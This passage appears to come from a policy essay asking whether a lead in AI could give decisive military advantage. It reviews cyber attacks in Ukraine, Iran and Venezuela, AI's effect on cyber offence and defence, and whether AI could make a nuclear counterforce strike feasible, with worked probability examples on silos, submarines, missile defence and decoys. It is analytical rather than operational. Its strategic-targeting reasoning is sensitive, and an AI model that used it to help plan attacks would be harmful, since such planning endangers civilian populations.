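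The attack began about an hour before the invasion, according to a British government statement reproduced in WiredGov's *Russia behind cyber attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022). The government called Russia "almost certainly responsible" and said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said the purpose was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022).

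Early reports suggested the attack had worked. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) describes an immediate and significant loss of communication for Ukraine's military. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, told reporters in March 2022 about a "really huge loss in communications".

Zhora later said that reporters had misunderstood him. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he explains that the satellite link was only a backup for the armed forces' landlines, which kept working, so commanders could still coordinate their units. Critics replied that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that it had too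 few Viasat terminals for the attack to have a huge effect, and that mobile networks never went down.

Zhora had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but his account is more specific than the early reports and at least one other person supports it. The Russians seem to have completed all four steps against a system that Ukraine could manage without. Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but the damage to modems lasted, and by the end of March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

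Jamming did more harm to Ukrainian command than the Viasat attack did. The commander of Ukraine's 1st Tank Brigade told The Washington Post that military communications had been "completely paralyzed". Some commanders had to travel to their troops' positions to give orders. The Post attributed the communications failure to jamming and didn't mention the Viasat attack.

### Iran and Venezuela

American and Israeli cyber operations in 2025 and 2026 apparently went better, but most public information about them comes from officials, many of them anonymous. These officials have reasons to advertise their successes and to hide how they achieved them.

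In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Several US officials say that Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, disrupted a system connected to the sites, which helped stop Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft. According to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), the operators attacked a weak point elsewhere on the network because breaking into a system at the fortified sites would have been harder. The disruption didn't need to last long because the bombardment took less than half an hour. But the Americans also used stealth bombers and decoy aircraft, according to DefenseScoop (2025), and the published accounts don't show how many Iranian missile launches the cyber attack prevented.

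The evidence is weaker for the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and many reports took this to mean a cyber attack. Officials have also credited cyber operations with disrupting radar and handheld radios. Cyber Command told Axios that it was "proud to support" the raid (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026), but that doesn't establish what Cyber Command did.

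Photographs and videos show heavy physical damage to at least three electrical substations. Grid experts told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the power cuts. A Venezuelan engineer said that only a few areas lost power, mostly for a couple of hours. RUSI points out that bombing was the surer way to cut the power, if that was the aim. Venezuela's grid had also been failing for years, so even a proven cyber attack on it would be weak evidence of what would work against China.

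Cyber operations played a clearer part in the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, on how Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence on Tehran, including access to nearly all of the city's traffic cameras. It used the cameras and hacked phone networks to confirm that Khamenei was meeting officials at his compound. It then disrupted mobile phones nearby so that his guards couldn't receive a warning, and killed him in an air strike.

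About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down its internet. Israeli sources said their surveillance became less useful once the bombing started, because people abandoned their routines and went to bunkers. Uren concludes that the attackers' cyber dominance was useful for only a few hours. That estimate may be too short, since cutting off the public doesn't necessarily cut off spies inside military networks. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said that cyber and space operations had supported the campaign throughout its first 57 hours.

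Caine also said that these operations left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. The attack may have confused Iran's commanders at first, but RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that Iran still struck American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates.

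In all three operations, the attackers had much stronger forces than their opponents. The cases support the claim that cyber attacks are most useful at the start of a war, but not the claim that a small lead in cyber capability would be enough against an equally strong opponent. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy researcher, told The Record that she would not generalise from Iran and Venezuela to a conflict with an adversary like China.

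### What AI adds to the attack

AI has become very good at breaking into practice systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two RAND tests that used the same hacking challenges. In the first, people with AI help had no statistically significant advantage over people without it, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In the second, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026, solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance.

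Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA has been testing against foreign systems, is stronger than the models in that test. *U.S. military wants AI dominance* quotes a recently departed senior official as saying that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Officials evidently think the model is valuable, but they didn't disclose the results of the NSA's tests.

Practice challenges mainly test whether a model can find and exploit a flaw. They provide much less evidence about whether it could stay hidden in a military network for a year or predict what will happen when it disables a server. A government also can't rehearse the whole attack on the real target without risking discovery.

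AI may matter more because it can do the work of scarce experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyber attacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers can't confidently predict the results, secrecy rules get in the way, and large operations need more experts than anyone has. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If ten specialists can prepare two attacks a year and AI makes them five times as productive, they can prepare ten. An advantage in computing power would then matter, in addition to the quality of the model, because a country with more chips can run more copies.

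Criminal intruders now take about half an hour on average to move from one part of a victim's network to another, down from 48 minutes a year earlier and almost 100 minutes in 2021, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike that Uren reports. AI explains only part of the drop, because times were already falling before attackers had today's tools.

According to Uren, AI lets these attackers use their old methods faster but hasn't given them new ones, so defenders mainly need to do the basics well and more quickly. That is reassuring about criminals who use widely available models, but a government with a better private model and years to prepare could be much more dangerous.

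### What AI adds to the defence

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, partly because it can easily speed up tasks like finding flaws and tricking people into giving up passwords. Its long-term effect is less clear. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that AI will help each side in some ways.

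The best argument for the defence is that AI could prevent flaws in code. An attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines, while the defender has to protect everything. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues suggest in their RAND report that AI could start to reverse this advantage by writing code with far fewer flaws.

Suppose Red's command network has 50 serious flaws and Blue has a 5 percent chance of finding each one before the war. Blue then has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If Red rewrites the software so that it has only five serious flaws, Blue's chance falls to 23 percent. If Blue's AI were 10 percent better at finding each flaw, that chance would rise only to 25 percent. Better code would therefore protect Red from a rival with a small edge, unless only Blue's AI could find the remaining flaws.

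But armed forces can't replace all their software at once. If Red rewrites four-fifths of it and the flaws were evenly spread, 10 flaws remain in the old part and 4 in the new part. Blue still has a 51 percent chance of finding at least one. Some old weapons may be impossible to patch, because the manufacturer has closed or the computer inside can't run newer software. The military's civilian suppliers have similar problems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes companies that depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install updates quickly. An attacker who can't get into an army's network might get into the network of a railway or power company that the army relies on.

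AI can also help defenders catch intruders sooner. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected a break-in to its network almost instantly with the help of AI agents. Faster detection would be especially useful against an attack that takes years to prepare. In the earlier example, Blue had a 15 percent chance of keeping access to all three networks for six months. If AI raised Red's monthly chance of discovering each intrusion from 10 to 20 percent, Blue's chance would fall below 2 percent.

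However, an AI that monitors a whole network needs access to all of it, which makes the AI an excellent target. ScienceBlog compares taking over such a system to being handed the keys. Red could limit the damage by letting the AI raise alarms but not change anything, though its response to an attack would then be slower.

Backup communications protect against flaws that nobody has found. Suppose Red's commanders can use landlines, radios, mobile phones or satellites, and Blue has an independent 80 percent chance of cutting each one. Blue then has only a 41 percent chance of cutting all four. A 10 percent improvement, to 88 percent for each link, raises this to 60 percent. The more links Blue has to cut, the more such an improvement proportionally raises its chance of cutting them all, and with four links the toy formula's *k* is exactly 4. But Red can cancel the improvement by adding three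 more independent links that are equally vulnerable.

This only works if the backups are separate. Two links that pass through the same exchange, or run the same faulty program, may fail together. A courier or a simple field telephone is slower, but no cyber attack on the main network can disable it. Red can also tell its units in advance what to do if they lose contact, as armies that use mission command already try to do. Such orders would make a cyber attack much less useful, but they would also make it harder for Red's leaders to stop the fighting, which would be especially dangerous if the orders covered nuclear forces.

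## Whether an AI lead could expose nuclear arsenals

A nuclear-armed country whose leaders have been cut off can still destroy the attacker's cities if enough of its weapons survive and their crews can fire them. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike "second-strike capability". As long as both sides have it, even a country with far better AI has to limit what it demands of the other.

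To take that ability away, the leader would need a successful counterforce strike, an attack that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large AI lead could make such a strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think it probably won't (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours podcast, 2026).

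### What the attacker has to destroy

The big nuclear powers spread their weapons around so that no single method of attack can destroy them all:

| Part of the arsenal | What protects it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Thick concrete, and the option of launching within minutes | An almost direct hit before the missile leaves |
| Mobile launchers (Russia and China only) | Moving and hiding | Each truck's position when the weapon lands |
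| Submarines at sea | Depth, quiet and an enormous ocean | The position of every submarine at the same time |
| Warning and command systems | Many separate sensors, links and deputies | Enough delay to destroy the weapons before anyone orders a launch |
| Missiles that survive | Numbers and decoys | A missile defence that stops all of them |

Bombers are easier to destroy in peacetime because they sit on known airfields. Russia and China also keep their mobile launchers in garrisons unless there is a crisis, so an attacker who achieved surprise would have to search only for the submarines already at sea. If the victim had warning, it would move its launchers onto the roads and send more submarines out of port.

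The attack would be enormous even if it required little searching for targets. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, describes a plan that the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out in 2006 for an American strike on Russia, using 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. An attack on the United States would also risk retaliation by British and French submarines.

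### How close to perfect the strike must be

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a country's 300 warheads, and each chance is independent, about 15 warheads survive. At 99 percent, about three survive, and the attacker has only a 5 percent chance of destroying all 300. At 99.9 percent, its chance of destroying all 300 rises to 74 percent (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). A small improvement can therefore greatly increase the chance of destroying the whole arsenal, but only for an attacker that is already almost perfect.

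Missile defence helps because a warhead then has to escape twice. If the strike misses 1 percent of warheads and the defence lets through 10 percent of those, only 0.1 percent arrive. Each cell below gives the average number that arrive, followed by the chance that none does:

| Share of warheads the strike destroys | No missile defence | Defence stops 55% | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 (1 in 5 million) | 7 (0.1%) | 1.5 (22%) |
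| 99% | 3 (5%) | 1.4 (26%) | 0.3 (74%) |
| 99.9% | 0.3 (74%) | 0.1 (87%) | 0.03 (97%) |

These figures unrealistically assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose the country keeps its 300 warheads on three submarines, with 100 on each, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of sinking each submarine. On average three warheads still survive, as in the table. But the attacker now has a 97 percent chance of destroying them all and a 3 percent chance of facing at least 100.

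A mistake that affects the whole strike would be worse. The software that identifies launchers might be wrong about what a launcher looks like, or a cyber attack on the warning system might fail. Suppose a strike on 300 warheads has a 90 percent chance of going as planned, in which case each warhead has a separate 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed. If the plan goes wrong, the strike destroys only 80 percent of the warheads and 60 survive. The attacker then has a 67 percent chance overall of destroying everything. Perfect weapons would raise this only to 90 percent, because they wouldn't correct the mistake. If the plan went wrong, even a defence that stopped 90 percent of warheads would on average let six of the 60 through.

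Governments can't easily measure such risks in advance. To be 95 percent confident that its weapons fail less than once in a thousand attempts, an attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. It can't test them even once against the real target. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rehearsing a cyber attack on the enemy's actual nuclear networks might look like the beginning of a first strike. AI could run millions of simulations instead, but all of them could share the same wrong assumption. The Sparrow missile did far worse over Vietnam than in tests, and a shortfall a hundredth as large could be disastrous for a nuclear attacker.

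Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that a 95 percent effective strike would change very little. The Pentagon estimates that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so such a strike would leave about 30. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that goes further, arguing that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack because a small chance of retaliation is enough. That seems right for a leader who can wait, but less certain for one who expects to be attacked anyway.

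### Silos and the minutes before impact

Silos have become much easier to destroy, and AI had little to do with it. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017 better guidance had raised this to about 90 percent.

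If each shot is independent, two such warheads have a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo and three have a 99.9 percent chance. An attacker that fired 600 warheads at 200 silos, three at each, would have an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. In 1985 it would have needed 49 warheads per silo, or 9,800 in total, to have a 99 percent chance of destroying each one.

More accurate missiles can also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale reports that a missile that typically lands within 50 metres of its target could destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres would need only 0.3 kilotons. He guesses that a strike with such weapons would kill tens of thousands of people. A 1986 simulation of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton weapons estimated 2 to 15 million deaths from fallout alone. A death toll in the tens of thousands might make a leader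 more willing to consider an attack, but no intercontinental missile is known to be that accurate yet.

However, accurate warheads can't destroy missiles that have already left their silos. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires its missiles once its sensors detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Infrared satellites can detect its launch, and ground radars can confirm its path about 15 minutes before impact. Leaders then have to identify the attacker, choose a response and send the order, and crews have to carry it out.

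An attacker can try to leave the other side's leaders too little time to respond. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast can reach targets far inland in about ten minutes. Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the situation and respond. Pimpale guesses that jamming, cyber attacks and killing national leaders would delay retaliation by another ten minutes. Killing the leaders would also remove the people who could surrender.

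AI might help most with a cyber attack, which Winter-Levy considers the most likely way for AI to affect nuclear command. But the American nuclear command system has more than 150 separate systems, and many such military networks aren't connected to the internet. Pimpale thinks it would be hard to cut off silos that have many buried cables. Submarines are easier to isolate because few radio signals reach them underwater, though losing contact doesn't necessarily stop a submarine from firing. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system can give officers in a bunker the authority to launch.

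Nobody outside the American, Russian and Chinese governments knows how quickly they would really launch. In 1997 an American official said US policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. Russia's 2024 policy says Russia might use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable information about a massive launch against it, and a Chinese military document says China can fire before the enemy's warheads arrive.

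Launch on warning costs little as a defense against accurate missiles, but it risks a launch by mistake. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call reporting that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from waking Carter when he learned from a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile launch. If launch on warning carried a 1 percent risk of a mistaken launch each year, the risk over 30 years would be 26 percent. A country that feared its rival's AI might accept that risk long before the rival could disarm it.

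Pimpale considers beating launch on warning the most achievable part of a first strike and the part that depends least on AI. A small AI lead would therefore add little to that part, except perhaps in cyberattacks.

### Tracking mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that finding such missiles has become easier, because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved and computers process their data faster. AI suits this work because armed forces already collect more satellite pictures than their analysts can examine, and there are plenty of images to train on, since China has paraded many of its launchers through Beijing.

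The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher depends heavily on how recently it was seen. Suppose a launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. A satellite saw the launcher 30 minutes ago, and the attacker's missile needs another ten minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 33 kilometres of that sighting, and covering that circle would take at least 45 warheads. If satellites watch the launcher continuously until the missile leaves, it has only ten minutes to move, and covering the smaller circle would take at least three.

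Commercial radar satellites can already detect moving trucks. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a system for tracking moving vehicles in 2028, and China is working on something similar. He thinks either country could build continuous coverage without any lead in AI. If so, a small AI lead would mainly help software recognise mobile missile launchers more quickly and accurately.

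But the defender's best responses hardly need AI. Doubling the launcher's speed to 100 kilometres an hour would quadruple the area it could reach, so the attacker would need 12 warheads instead of three. Russia or China could also cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. Both sides of this debate rely on *Tracking mobile missiles*, a 2025 paper by Thomas MacDonald of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that discusses several such countermeasures. Lalwani concludes from it that simple measures can keep launchers hidden. Pimpale accepts that a defender could put most of these measures in place within months.

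Pimpale replies that the attacker can respond in turn. Satellites with suitable lasers might detect exhaust gas leaking through a mesh tunnel. The defender would then have to seal and ventilate the tunnels or run its trucks on electricity. Eventually it would have an expensive network of fixed shelters, similar to the ones the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. This is a good argument that mobile launchers will become more expensive to protect, but not that an attacker could find them all. Pimpale expects many to survive a strike on fully protected tunnels.

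In a letter hosted by the American Physical Society, physicists make a related criticism of Lieber and Press's article. They argue that it lists better sensors but never compares improvements in seeking with improvements in hiding, so it doesn't show that the seeker will win. A Chinese attack on the United States wouldn't need to find mobile launchers, because America has none and keeps much of its arsenal at sea instead.

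### Finding submarines

Missile submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The Soviet boats were noisy, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid underwater microphones. Winter-Levy agrees that the Americans were good at tracking them, partly because the Soviets were slow to adapt, but says the Americans were never good enough at it for a disarming strike. Submarines have since become so quiet that two sometimes collide because neither has heard the other.

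Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. At that rate, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's planned life. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates. The problem is real because a navy can update its sonar analysis software in weeks but can't rebuild a submarine that quickly. Pimpale thinks a new class would take at least five to seven years to build, even with very advanced AI.

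But a century of research wouldn't remove the physical limits. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive detects it only ten times as far away. According to Pimpale, China developed a superconducting magnetic sensor in 2017 that could detect a submarine from 6 kilometres. Each sensor would cover about 113 square kilometres. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres, and covering 20 million would take about 177,000 sensors. Covering the Yellow Sea, where some Chinese submarines probably patrol, would take about 3,500, though the Chinese navy would try to remove them.

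Satellites can search much larger areas. Radar can sometimes detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface, especially if the submarine is moving fast at a shallow depth. Laser pulses can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud, and neither method works through sea ice. A submarine can respond by going deeper, slowing down or moving under the ice. Pimpale therefore expects the attacker to need underwater drones to follow each submarine once another sensor has found it. Most such drones can't yet travel far enough or communicate secretly over long distances, according to Winter-Levy.

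False alarms also limit submarine detection. Suppose a system searches 20 million square kilometres, one square kilometre at a time, and mistakes empty water for a submarine once in a million squares. Each search would produce about 20 false submarines, while the United States normally has eight or nine real ones at sea. A stricter system would raise fewer false alarms but also miss the faintest real signals. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that this trade-off limits what better signal processing can achieve, particularly when the defender uses jamming and decoys.

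Stefanick also explains why new sensors may help the defender more. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in "bastions", waters near home that their ships, aircraft and mines protect. They can install and repair sensors there much more easily than the United States can, and use them to detect American attack submarines searching for the missile submarines. The number of US nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

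Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, also considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. He assesses quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI analysis of sound from passive sonar (microphones that listen without sending out pulses) improves detection, and only gradually. By contrast, the Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) presents a study by the university's researchers, who expected the oceans to become broadly transparent within about 30 years.

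Governments are spending money as if they might be able to find hidden nuclear forces. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer Chinese network that runs from the seabed to space. Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data while practising submarine hunts in August 2025. Even if the network works well near China, American missile submarines can patrol far away.

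Stefanick and Sanchez are more convincing about the next decade, because they examine particular methods and their limits, but they can't rule out a method nobody has thought of. Pimpale suggests detecting neutrinos, which reactors emit in huge numbers and no submarine can shield. Neutrinos pass through almost everything, including detectors, so detectors have to be very large. One well-known detector uses about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that certain quantum effects could shrink detectors drastically, but admits that nobody knows whether this is physically possible. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the idea because detectors have improved, but notes that a detailed Cold War study was rather negative. If finding submarines this way depends on a discovery, a country slightly ahead in AI might make it first, but it would still have to build the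 detectors.

### The price of a missile shield

Since a strike will probably miss some weapons, Pimpale relies on missile defence to stop those. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend the whole country, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 percent, but the interceptors would then run out after 11 warheads, and one surviving submarine could carry many more.

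The historical problem with missile defense has been the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar the enemy spends. In Pimpale's example, an enemy missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, or $10 for every $1. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would spend 10 cents for every $1. Pimpale expects AI to achieve this by doing most of the engineering and paperwork.

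His evidence supports a smaller saving. He cites the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. That may be possible, since some parts are expensive only because suppliers sell so few of them. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

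Pimpale forecasts that the price of a ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million to $3 million. But each one also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI won't make the silo cheaper to build. With a silo for each interceptor, the total would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction. He suggests housing several interceptors together to share the silo cost.

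He also proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles just after launch, before the warheads separate. Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era programme, originally called for 10,000, and the Trump administration has revived the idea in its Golden Dome missile-defence project. Pimpale puts the cost at about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. His estimate assumes that launches cost $100 a kilogram instead of today's roughly $1,600, and that each interceptor costs $100,000 instead of the roughly $1 million estimated for Brilliant Pebbles. At the higher prices, the total would be about $250 billion to $300 billion. More than half of the saving comes from cheaper rockets, which wouldn't necessarily require a lead in AI.

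The bigger difficulty is that most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. Pimpale assumes that it takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten launched from the same place in quick succession. At his prices, each extra missile in such a salvo would force the defender to spend another $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the cost of a $1 million missile and 20 times the cost of a $100 million one.

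A submarine might carry 20 missiles, so the orbiting interceptors couldn't stop them all. Pimpale therefore adds ground-based interceptors that each carry dozens of small "kill vehicles". To tell decoys from real warheads, he would use lasers to push gently on every object in space, because a light decoy would move more. He thinks the ground-based interceptors could probably stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each, though nobody has built anything close to such a system.

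Winter-Levy is much more pessimistic about the costs. He says the United States is discussing a missile defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He expects AI to help predict flight paths and recognise decoys, but points out that rivals will hide or falsify the test data the AI would learn from. An enemy could also avoid the defence, for example with nuclear-armed underwater drones.

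A small AI lead changes the cost-exchange ratio even less. Pimpale assumes that AI cuts the leader's costs while the rival's stay the same. But a rival a few months behind would soon get most of the same savings. Suppose AI makes the leader's interceptors ten times cheaper, at $1 million each, and the rival's missiles nine times cheaper, at about $111,000. The leader would still have to spend $9 for every $1 its rival spends, down from $10.

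### How long the lead would have to last

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to four years to build systems for finding submarines and three to five years to build missile defence. His argument is about a lead so large that the rival can't keep up, and he says a smaller lead makes success less likely.

Suppose the United States develops good enough AI in January 2032 and finishes its satellites and interceptors four years later. If China is six months behind in AI, it has equally good AI for the last three and a half years of construction. It can use that AI to design decoys and quieter submarines, or to copy the American system. Only a lead of about four years would keep China from having such AI before the system is finished, and even then China could use existing technology to cover its roads and build more missiles.

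China has shown that it can expand its arsenal quickly. According to the Pentagon, it went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and may have 1,000 by 2030. If the outcome for each warhead is independent, an attacker facing 300 warheads needs a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one to have a 74 percent chance of destroying them all. Against 1,000 warheads, it needs a 99.97 percent chance for each one to have the same overall chance. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia all want to modernise their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

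A very fast takeoff could shorten the construction time. If robot factories could build the satellites and interceptors in months, as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of months might be enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could improve faster than rivals adapt, and that this would open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". But they doubt that armed forces would integrate the new systems as quickly as AI researchers invented them, especially since a mistake could provoke nuclear retaliation. Pimpale also worries that mass production depends on unwritten factory know-how, which would be hard for AI to learn.

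A short lead could also matter if the hardware were already in place. The United States plans to put vehicle-tracking satellites and missile interceptors into orbit for other stated reasons, and China is building ocean sensors. Better software could make this equipment more effective within weeks, and Winter-Levy notes that a rival might not notice the improvement. A cautious rival would therefore have to prepare for the best software the equipment might ever run, and start digging tunnels and building missiles when it saw the hardware being deployed.

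## Defence by hiding, decoys and deception

Tunnels are an expensive way to hide missile launchers. Fake launchers are much cheaper, and armies also use fakes to protect radars, tanks and artillery.

Military leaders have predicted for decades that sensors would defeat such tricks. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Lin (2025) quotes him in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of the book of the same name by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. That quarter-century is over, and Ukraine still hides Patriot air-defence systems from Russia. Similar predictions continue, however. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of Anduril, who expects hiding to become far more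 difficult, if not impossible.

### Fog of war machines

Burdette and colleagues treat hiding versus finding as one of four basic contests in war. AI helps the finder by searching satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than people can. But according to ScienceBlog, they expect the uncertainty in which commanders act, known as the "fog of war", to persist and perhaps grow, because AI will help the hider too.

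Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, call software that plans deception automatically a "fog of war machine". Suppose one is protecting a missile battalion. It predicts when enemy satellites will pass overhead and moves the real launchers between passes. Meanwhile, it sends robotic decoys down other roads and transmits fake radio messages from an empty forest. Occasionally it lets the enemy see a real launcher that is about to leave, so that the enemy keeps watching the wrong place.

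Geist and Blumenthal think militaries have underused deception because they planned it haphazardly. British planning in the Second World War was rather amateurish, though it still convinced Germany that the Allies would land near Calais instead of in Normandy. Commanders also hesitate to commit troops and equipment to a deception that does more harm than good if the enemy sees through it.

AI can make better fakes as well as better plans. In one method, a program generates fake images while a second program tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. Geist and Blumenthal expect the same method to work for radar and other sensor data. The hiding side could also make real things look fake, for example by adding signs of forgery to its genuine radio messages.

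The hider has the advantage of knowing its own forces. It can record its launchers with every kind of sensor and improve its decoys until its own software can't distinguish them from the real launchers. The finder has to learn from whatever data it can collect, some of which will be false.

A side that can see all of an enemy's forces can still misjudge what the enemy intends. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* points out that the Romans at Cannae could see nearly all of Hannibal's army. They lost because they misread how he planned to use it.

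### One launcher and nine decoys

Suppose an attacker sees ten missile launchers, nine of which are perfect decoys, and each missile destroys whatever it hits. The attacker has to fire ten missiles to be sure of destroying the real launcher. If it fires one at a time and can tell from the wreckage when it has hit the real one, it needs 5.5 missiles on average, but the real launcher may drive away in the meantime.

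Most decoys aren't perfect. Suppose the attacker's software recognises the real launcher 90 percent of the time and the attacker fires at everything the software marks as real. The table shows the effect of mistaking fewer decoys for launchers, with invented prices of $1 million for a missile and $10,000 for a decoy:

| Share of decoys mistaken for launchers | Missiles fired, on average, for a 90% chance of a kill | Attacker's extra cost for each added decoy |
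|---|---|---|
| No software, targets chosen at random | 9 | $900,000 |
| 20% | 2.7 | $200,000 |
| 18% | 2.5 | $180,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 1.0 | $10,000 |

An attacker gains far more from having a fairly good classifier (software that sorts objects into types) than from having one slightly better than the enemy's. Going from no classifier to one with a 20 percent error rate saves more than six missiles. Cutting the error rate from 20 to 18 percent saves less than a fifth of a missile, which the defender can cancel by adding a tenth decoy.

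Each added decoy costs the attacker more than it costs the defender until the error rate falls to 1 percent. Cheaper weapons would help the attacker more than most software improvements. If the attacker used $50,000 drones instead of missiles, a $10,000 decoy would need an error rate of 20 percent to break even.

### Why combining sensor data is hard

According to ScienceBlog, the hider should do well because combining data from many sensors is an "NP-hard" mathematical problem, so no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time.

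Suppose three sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles. Software has to work out which three detections belong to each vehicle, and there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to group them. Known methods can quickly find the best match for two sensors without trying every combination, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every large case with three or more. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

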